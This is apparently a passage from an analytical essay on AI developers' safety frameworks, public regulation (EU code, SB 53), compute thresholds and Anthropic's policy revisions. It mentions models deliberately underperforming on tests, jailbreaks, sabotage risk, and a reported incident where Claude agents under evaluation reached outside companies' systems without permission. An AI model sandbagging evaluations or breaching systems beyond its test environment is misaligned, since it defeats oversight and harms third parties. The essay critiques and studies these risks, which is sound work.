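Five of the seven steps depend on judgement at both companies. A sixth partly does at Google DeepMind, which acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A leverage ratio needs judgement mainly when the regulator chooses the minimum. Dividing the process differently would change the count. Judgement can also be useful, since a biologist may notice a danger that a test score doesn't reflect.

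The larger problem is that the company makes these judgements about its own product and benefits from a reassuring answer, as banks did with their internal models. Banks at least had to report a probability of default, which Behn and colleagues could later compare with actual defaults. Neither AI framework requires the company to publish a probability of harm, so the error in a verdict of "acceptable" can't be measured in the same way.

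More documentation doesn't necessarily solve this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts on threat modelling, each capability level, outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperformed. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the report's 217 pages but complained that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant.

### Three public schemes

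Governments have started to build on these company documents. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of Californian and European law. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, so an outsider has to read both to know what OpenAI has promised.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, whose safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. Signatories must write a framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office and disclose serious incidents. They must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each danger, they define measurable tiers of risk and justify which tiers they will accept.

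California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new model. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm is higher, at thousands of people.

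The third scheme is the four-step accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

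| | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that sign, mainly for models above $10^{25}$ training operations | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company, which must justify its choice to the AI Office | The company | The company |
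| Outside check | The AI Office and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | The public and the state's attorney general | An external auditor |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | None |

The accord is the shortest and least strict of the three, and the EU code is the longest and strictest. Because length and strictness rise together, this ranking can't show which matters more. All three schemes let the company set the most important number, the acceptable level of risk. Outsiders can most easily check deadlines and publication duties, but a company could meet all of those and still release a dangerous model.

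Another weakness of SB 53 is that it gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Suppose one company promises to delay any release until two outside laboratories have tested the safeguards, and another promises to "take appropriate measures". If both release a model untested, the state has a strong case against the first and a weak one against the second. The EU code reduces this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain.

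### Training computation as a trigger

The simplest rule in either law is the one that decides which models it covers. Both laws count the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × $10^{25}$ operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

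A regulator can also check the figure against the length of the training run. If 16,000 chips each do 4 × $10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the run should last about 65 days. The data centre's owner knows how many chips ran and for how long, so the developer isn't the only source of evidence.

This is a large advantage over a capability threshold, and there are others. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so the rule can apply before the model exists. More computation has also generally produced more capable models. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and most academics. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use computation as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look, and should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

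The main objection is that the link between computation and danger keeps changing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, four years after a model was trained with $10^{26}$ operations, a developer could match it with a sixty-fourth of the computation, about 1.6 × $10^{24}$ operations, which is below both thresholds. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that such thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk.

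Developers can also improve a model without much more training, by letting it reason for longer before it answers or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. OpenAI attributes its faster releases to advances in reasoning that add new abilities with less training. A specialised biological model may be dangerous while being too small to reach any general threshold.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't remove these problems. As leading developers spend more, the threshold will cover a growing number of ordinary models, and legislators will want to raise it. But raising it would exempt more of the small, efficient models that have become dangerous. To deal with this, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk, but allows exceptions. A developer can argue that its model is less risky than its size suggests, and the European Commission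 can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, which makes the rule more accurate but less simple.

How much a computation threshold's errors matter depends on what happens to the models that cross it. Wrongly including a harmless large model causes some wasted paperwork if the company only has to publish a framework, but the mistake would be much more serious if the model were banned. The case for a computation threshold is strongest where it only decides whom to inspect, though even then a regulator needs another way to find dangerous models below it.

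### When to write specific rules

Apart from this trigger and the reporting deadlines, both laws mostly state aims and let companies fill in the details. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended starting this way. They describe a spectrum from a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator doesn't know which behaviour would achieve its aim.

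Schuett and colleagues consider nine safety practices, including model evaluations and the protection of model weights, and expect the right balance between principles and specific rules to vary between them. They want policymakers to start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build regulators' expertise. They think rules should become more specific as knowledge improves.

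They also list the assumptions behind this advice. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to invent better practices, but their interests differ from the public's. Regulators have limited expertise and information, yet they can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. If any of these assumptions is wrong, relying more on rules might be better.

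The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can assess companies. A regulator applying a broad principle has to challenge the company's reading of it, and a company whose interests differ from the public's will bring its best experts to the argument. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, this is how a less expert regulator comes to approve arguments it can't follow. Schuett and colleagues anticipate the problem, so they call for close oversight and more expertise at the same time. A government that adopts the principles but postpones the oversight isn't following their advice. SB 53 comes close to doing this, since no state agency has to approve a framework. The EU's AI Office has more power to question one.

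Their spectrum also runs from general to specific, and a specific rule can be simple or elaborate. "Report a critical incident within 15 days" is specific and simple. A compulsory protocol for testing biological knowledge would be specific and elaborate, and it would become outdated much faster. The argument for waiting therefore applies mainly to detailed technical rules. It gives little reason to delay a few simple ones, such as a duty to let a named outside body test every large model before release.

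### Twelve companies and 65 criteria

Because the laws rely so heavily on what companies write, outsiders have begun to grade those documents. Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit SaferAI, published the most detailed attempt in December 2025. They turned established practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve companies' frameworks on each one. They published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

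The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it copied the best practice among the twelve companies.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
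| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for dangers nobody has yet identified. All scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Plans for preventing loss of control over a model tended to describe research instead of safeguards. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

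Stelling and colleagues found that safety frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in their rules for the biggest decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and finds that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

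Some commitments had also become weaker between versions without a clear explanation. Readers can easily miss such changes when frameworks are revised so often. Google DeepMind published four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI's version 2 helps by listing its main changes. Frequent revisions will also make the scores out of date. OpenAI promises another revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) already describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

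### Whether the scores measure safety

A company can raise its score by writing more, without changing what it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not follow what they publish, that their scores reflect the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. The Nimrod's safety case had a list of hazards, an independent adviser and a formal sign-off, so it would have earned credit for all three under a rubric based on those items.

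A simple control can also score too low on a rubric like this. A company's whole framework could be a one-sentence promise to release no model until an outside laboratory had spent a month trying and failing to defeat the model's safeguards. That framework would earn nothing on most of the 65 criteria, but it might still prevent more harm than a long document that scored 34%, if the laboratory were competent and the company kept its word.

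The data cover only twelve companies, too few to test reliably whether those with higher scores have fewer serious incidents. The correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant. The comparison could also mislead, because companies with the most capable models have both more staff to write frameworks and more dangerous products, so high scores might go with more incidents even if good frameworks prevented some of them. The rubric is justified by the example of aviation and nuclear power, but those industries' records don't show which of their many practices made them safe, or whether the same practices would work for AI.

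The 54% ceiling is also ambiguous. It may mean that even the industry's best practices are poor, or that the rubric includes criteria nobody yet knows how to meet, such as measuring how far a safeguard lowers the risk of an unprecedented disaster. The results partly support both readings. The ceiling is highest for governance, where companies can copy other industries, and lowest for risk analysis, where they would have to invent new methods. A low score for internal audit is therefore harder to excuse than a low score for risk analysis.

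The best defence of this grading is that nobody can check a commitment that a company hasn't stated. If a framework doesn't state how much risk the company will accept, outsiders can't tell when the company has accepted too much or quietly raised its limit. On this view, the scores measure how far outsiders can hold a company to account, and Stelling and colleagues largely interpret them that way. They conclude that current frameworks are better at helping companies develop their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

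This defence succeeds, but it supports precision more than length. An employee or a court could tell whether a short sentence like "The chief risk officer can stop a release" was true. Fifty pages on how the company "may consider" a pause would be no easier to check than five. The rubric was designed to expose false assurance in frameworks, but it gives the same false assurance to readers who treat a score of 34% as twice as safe as 17%.

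### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more radical criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and object that the companies listed and guarded against the dangers they could foresee without estimating the total risk, including from dangers they had missed. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a danger is no reason to treat it as small.

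Collman and colleagues also accuse companies of confusing test results with what a model can do. A test that fails to find a dangerous ability shows only that these testers, with these methods, didn't find it. The model might do better with other tools, or might deliberately underperform. To show the difference, they added words to the companies' own sentences, so that models which "pose risks" became models which the company *assesses* to pose risks.

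They want companies to estimate the chance of failure at each stage, and invented numbers show why. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability. There is a 5% chance that nobody thought of the danger, a 10% chance that the tests miss it if somebody did, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail if the tests find it. The chance that the danger gets through is then:

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.23$$

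Each stage looks fairly reliable on its own, but nearly a quarter of such dangers would get through. A framework that records only whether the model passed each stage would not show this.

Part of this criticism is now out of date. Collman and colleagues reviewed the first version of OpenAI's framework. In the second, OpenAI describes any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. OpenAI also asks for a cautious upper estimate if a model may be underperforming on purpose. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds with a margin for error and commits in its framework to keep looking for new kinds of risk.

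But the decision rules don't fully reflect these admissions. If a model's scores stay below the preset levels, OpenAI's advisory group may conclude that the model hasn't reached High capability and recommend no further action. Google DeepMind treats a model's risk as acceptable if its assessment finds that the model has reached none of the company's capability levels. Both companies can therefore treat a lower bound on a model's capabilities as an upper bound.

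The strongest reply to the demand for numbers is that nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. Any figure would be a guess, and a precise-looking guess can itself create false assurance, as banks' estimates of default risk did when they were too low. A company can also fairly say that a framework for known dangers isn't meant to cover unknown ones.

Collman and colleagues answer that a company should publish its risk estimate, even if it is a guess, so that others can criticise it. The German banks' errors were discovered only because the banks had written down a figure. A company that releases a model has also decided, at least implicitly, that the total risk is acceptable, whether or not its framework covers every danger. There is therefore a good case for publishing estimates, provided that companies give wide ranges and readers treat them as claims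 to test.

Collman and colleagues also believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current knowledge, but their criticism of the frameworks doesn't depend on that belief. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could equally ask a company to explain how it knows its claims are true. They haven't shown how confident the frameworks make people. The staff who wrote a framework and the officials who read it may both be less confident than its wording implies, and nobody has yet asked either group to put a number on their confidence.

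## What happened when AI developers applied their frameworks

A score for a framework's text can't show whether a company keeps its promises when doing so becomes difficult. Anthropic has the longest record of applying a framework. It published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The first version promised that the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, but Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026.

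### From threshold to pause

Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments about dangers that did not yet exist. They formed a chain:

1. If a model exceeded a set level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a dangerous weapon, it needed stricter safeguards.
2. The safeguards came in numbered packages called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 about misuse and about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
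3. If Anthropic couldn't meet the required level in time, it would pause training or delay release.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, made the third step explicit. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

As written, this is close to a simple control matched to risk, with one condition and one consequence, but the condition depended on an estimate of what a model could do. The first version tried to constrain that estimate with fixed numbers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff had to retest after three months of improvements, use 1% of computation to draw out a model's abilities, and keep a sixfold margin below the threshold. Version 2.0 (October 2024) lengthened the three months to six and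 replaced the other two numbers with general requirements. It also replaced preset tests with an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's reasons were that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say how big the margin should be. The policy therefore relied heavily on judgement well before version 3.0.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1 added thresholds but dropped a promise to define each level's tests before the company reached the level below. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do so and that the main threats didn't depend on insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

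The chain operated once at a high level, in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic hadn't established that a model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

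### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic gives three reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026: thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and one company could not meet the higher levels alone. RAND, an American research institute, designed its strictest security standard to stop the most capable state hackers, and says nobody can currently achieve it. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

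The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also creates a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the company grades itself on, and a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models.

| | Original chain | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
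| What triggers a response | A model reaches a set capability | The same, with fewer levels defined in advance |
| Response | Safeguards required for that level | The company's own plans; stricter measures are recommendations to the industry |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and it doesn't match them |
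| Outside check | Expert input, from version 2.0 | Full external review if a "highly capable" model's report has significant redactions |

The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't define them.

### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, has given the fullest inside account of how the old policy worked. He has an interest in defending the new policy, since he works for Anthropic and spent about a year pushing for the change. But he also credits the old policy with a success, and that part of his account deserves more trust because it doesn't help his case against the policy.

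The success was resistance to misuse. Anthropic built classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become this hard to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their restrictions) without something very like the policy. Besides the research, many teams had to build the classifiers into the product, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless questions they blocked, and get partners that sell access to Claude to run them too. A public target made all of those teams treat the work as a priority. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

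He reports mixed results on security. The policy led Anthropic to hire and build more, but much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. He worries that this drew attention away from dull, routine security work, where many small improvements would each protect against several threats. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access couldn't steal a model, and others thought it meant much less.

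His most important claim is that he felt enormous pressure during risk assessments to conclude that models hadn't reached the next capability thresholds or that safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared one of those thresholds crossed, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown, because the matching safeguards were out of reach. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't check that.

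The German banks faced the same incentive, and their risk estimates were much more accurate while those estimates didn't affect how much capital they had to hold. Karnofsky expects a similar gain in honesty now that a finding of high risk no longer brings a heavy penalty. However, the banks still had to hold a fixed amount of capital against their loans during that time. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards as a minimum, but it didn't replace the pause with a fixed requirement of similar strictness.

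### Replies from outside

Williams and Freund assessed the revision in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, though the views are their own. They disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and reserve the right to relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from looser ones and promises to tighten them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

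In their view, Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and say why. They prefer the third, because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They also welcome Risk Reports that cover some models used only inside the company.

Williams and Freund remain concerned that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the retreat without the extra disclosure. Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest that it could at least have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Both would be simple controls, since an outsider with access to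 the budget or board minutes could check them.

They also thought that a company so worried about its rivals should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting California's SB 53 and delaying a model.

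Zvi's criticism of version 3.0 is mostly about trust. He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change early instead of waiting until the promise constrained it. But people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for the company or support it, and he says Anthropic should face consequences for breaking it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One employee, Drake Thomas, concedes that the first version and many of his colleagues' statements made the commitments sound far more rigid than they turned out to be. Zvi now reads every commitment in the policy as a statement of intent.

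The promise to pause was the plainest sentence in version 1.0, and it is one of the clearest cases of false assurance in the AI record. A reader might have been unsure what ASL-4 would require but quite sure that Anthropic would stop if it fell short, even though its board could remove the promise.

Karnofsky argues that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. Zvi replies that, if so, a company that stops making firm commitments leaves legislators with less they can easily require. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a threshold that halts work, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

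### Strictness and structure changed together

The revision can't show whether simple or complex frameworks work better, because Anthropic changed the policy's strictness and structure at the same time.

| Version | Structure | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fewer fixed numbers, more argument and reporting | Less frequent testing, same central pledge |
| 2.1, March 2025 | More thresholds | Mixed |
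| 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | Lower for theft by insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One threshold for automated research instead of two; new reports and goals | Lower for future models, unchanged for existing safeguards, higher for disclosure |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Thresholds redefined | Mostly clarification, with more scope for external review |

After a serious accident, one critic could blame the removal of the pause and another could blame the growth in reports. Version 2.2 changed only how strict the rules were, and only for one kind of thief, and nobody has measured its effect.

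The revision would have been more useful, at least for research, if it had kept the pause and replaced the ambiguous trigger with one that outsiders could observe. Anthropic would probably object that any observable trigger would be a poor guide to danger, and the difficulties with computation thresholds partly support that objection.

### The threshold of November 2026

The first major test of Anthropic's new policy came soon and concerned its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The policy includes this threshold because such AI could make every other danger develop faster. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

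The policy defines twice the rate as two years' progress in one. If computation and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, together they make a ninefold gain. At twice the rate the gain is:

$$9^2 = 81$$

This threshold is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity, because research also needs computation. It is hard to measure too. Anthropic has rewritten it twice since February and acknowledges in the changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

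*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the company's documents, several of which it filed before going public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private risk report that METR was allowed to read.

| Date | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Research faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version | Best estimate just under 2, and plausibly above it |
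| 2 November | Prospectus for investors | May meet it imminently |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Met, judging by expected future models and the overall pace |

METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one, a difference far too small to measure. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own estimate of the acceleration was about 2, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. A numerical rule still requires judgement when nobody can measure the quantity that closely. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the company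 had not crossed the line in July, but Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read her colleagues' report and thought it already had.

Karnofsky's theory predicts that a company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold when the consequences are milder. Anthropic declared this threshold crossed nine months after it removed the pause, based on a forecast. But either of two other changes could have prompted the declaration. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company that sells shares can face legal claims if its prospectus misleads investors.

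The August report is evidence against the theory. No pause depended on its findings, yet the public version was more reassuring than the private one, and METR thought it understated the acceleration. Money and reputation can put pressure on a risk assessment even when the policy attaches no penalty to its findings. METR did agree, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

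Outsiders had trouble judging any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason for them, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised a further report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

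Under the old policy, a comparable finding would have required either safeguards that Anthropic thought unachievable or a pause. Under version 3.4, the finding commits the company to ambitious security research, full records of critical AI development, checks on its models' behaviour and better testing of its defences. Anthropic had already met a Roadmap goal for the last of these. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October, nearly three months early, Anthropic had built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks and compared it with the outside hackers the company pays to find them. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results, although Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and marked the goal complete itself.

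It is less clear whether the policy now requires external review. The requirement applies when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic says its newest released model has not met the threshold, although its research as a whole has.

### When agents under test reached outside systems

The accidents of 2026 had little to do with these thresholds. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and got into real companies' systems without permission, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The incidents happened during evaluations dating back to April, so version 3 of the policy was in force throughout.

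The failed safeguard seems to have been a basic one. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that its models had bad goals, though it later backed away from this account, according to Calvin's list. Isolating a test from other people's computers is ordinary engineering, and someone can check the isolation before the test begins. Anthropic's change of position matters because a model that finds itself in someone else's system could also stop. If it continues, its training has failed too, and training is a far less basic safeguard.

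The published policy offered little protection here. Version 3.0 had removed all mention of cyber operations, which earlier versions had only kept under assessment. The nearest category covers AI that could sabotage its developer's work and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe, a much larger harm than breaking into a few companies. Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, did cover the subject, with sections on isolating models during training and evaluation, monitoring them there, and reviewing a model before staff use it.

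Agents that OpenAI was testing also reached outside systems in 2026, while its 2025 Preparedness Framework was in force. Most of the framework's steps lead up to a decision about release, but a developer's agents may have spent weeks working inside the company by then. OpenAI's November 2026 account does treat internal use separately.

### Neglected basics or missing rules

The companies may have neglected basic controls while they wrote elaborate documents, but the evidence is inconclusive. The misconfiguration fits this explanation, as do Karnofsky's worry about routine security and the placement of the August report's section on isolating models on page 82, in an appendix. But Karnofsky was worried about security in general, and nobody has shown that the people who wrote the frameworks would otherwise have been checking how staff set up their tests. A company with a one-page policy, or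 none, could have made the same mistake.

The other explanation is that the frameworks contained too little about internal testing, whatever their length. The texts support this explanation better. Most of the steps in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks concern release. Calvin objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for its legal duties contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Version 3.4 does include a plan to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for trouble, but as a response to the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic declared only in November. The plan was already a Roadmap goal in February, so the company knew it was worth doing.

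Both explanations can be true, because a framework can be long and still omit the rule that matters, much as the Nimrod's safety case missed the fatal hazard. For these incidents, the missing rule could have been one line: no test of an agent starts until someone outside the team has confirmed that the agent can't reach real systems. This rule is simple, strict and easy to audit, and developers could have added it to any of the frameworks without removing anything.

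To choose between the explanations, an investigator would need to know whether staff had a written rule on isolating tests and whether they followed it. If they ignored a written rule, more text would not have helped. Lawsuits may reveal some of this, because a court can order a company to produce internal records that no framework requires it to publish. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that AI companies now face claims over loss of control of their systems.

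### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before a training run continues. The check would then happen while a model's abilities are still growing, instead of just before release. Anthropic recommends something similar for the industry. It now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. Karnofsky compares this to a drug company having to persuade a regulator.

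Engineers could write the safety case for a training run while their decisions were fresh and they could still change them, whereas the Nimrod's was a late reconstruction. But a stopped run leaves very expensive computers idle, so the developer would face the kind of pressure Karnofsky describes, and probably more of it. The proposal therefore depends on who judges the argument. If the developer does, people could end up writing safety cases just to restart the machines. Version 3.4 says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are good enough.

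The timing of the checks could be much simpler than their content. Anthropic's early policy called for comprehensive testing each time effective computation, a measure that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. A plain version of that rule could use computation alone. If the first check came at $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a run that ended at $10^{26}$ would stop three times:

$$4 \times 10^{24}, \quad 1.6 \times 10^{25}, \quad 6.4 \times 10^{25}$$

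An auditor could confirm from the data centre's records that the run had stopped each time. Judging whether the developer's argument for restarting was good enough would take an expert whom the developer didn't pay.

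## Tests that could separate useful detail from false assurance

An outside expert can judge whether one safety argument is sound. To learn whether long frameworks or short lists generally lead to better judgements, researchers would have to apply both to the same cases and compare the results. They would also have to make the two equally strict, which Anthropic's revision and most of the banking reforms did not do.

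### Making two sets of rules equally strict

A set of rules that blocks every release will stop every dangerous model, so counting the dangerous models blocked is not enough to judge the rules. Researchers can also test harmless systems. They would adjust the pass marks until the simple and complex rules block the same share of harmless systems, say one in ten, and then compare how many dangerous ones each set blocks. Aikman and colleagues did something similar when they scaled one capital rule until it required the same average capital as another.

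A team with a long framework may find more faults simply because it works for three weeks instead of three days. Giving both teams the same number of hours would show which rules help a team find more faults in that time. Letting each team take as long as its rules require would be closer to what a company would experience, but then the extra time could explain why one team found more faults.

Before anyone sees the results, the people who apply the rules and those who rely on the verdicts should write down what share of faults they expect the rules to catch. Otherwise, a test can measure how well the rules work but not how much false assurance they give.

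### Several teams, one system

A test could give twenty teams the same model and the same file of evidence. Ten teams would use a short list and ten a long framework, all without conferring. Each team would decide whether to release the model and say how sure it is. The researchers would then calculate the share of pairs of teams within each group that made the same decision. If ten teams split five against five, 20 of the 45 pairs agree, or 44%. If they split nine against one, 36 pairs agree, or 80%.

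If teams agreed more often under the long framework than under the short list, that would suggest the extra text settles questions the short list leaves open. If they agreed less often but each team was more confident in its answer, that would be a sign of false assurance.

Teams can agree and still be wrong, as the banks in the Basel Committee's same-portfolio exercise could have been. They can also agree by chance, since two teams that each approve 90% of systems at random will agree 82% of the time. The test therefore needs several systems, including some that ought to fail.

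AI developers have come closest to this test with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one internal and one by METR. The reviewers didn't work blind. METR (2025) asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review. The revisions probably improved both documents, but they may also have removed disagreements that a test would need to count.

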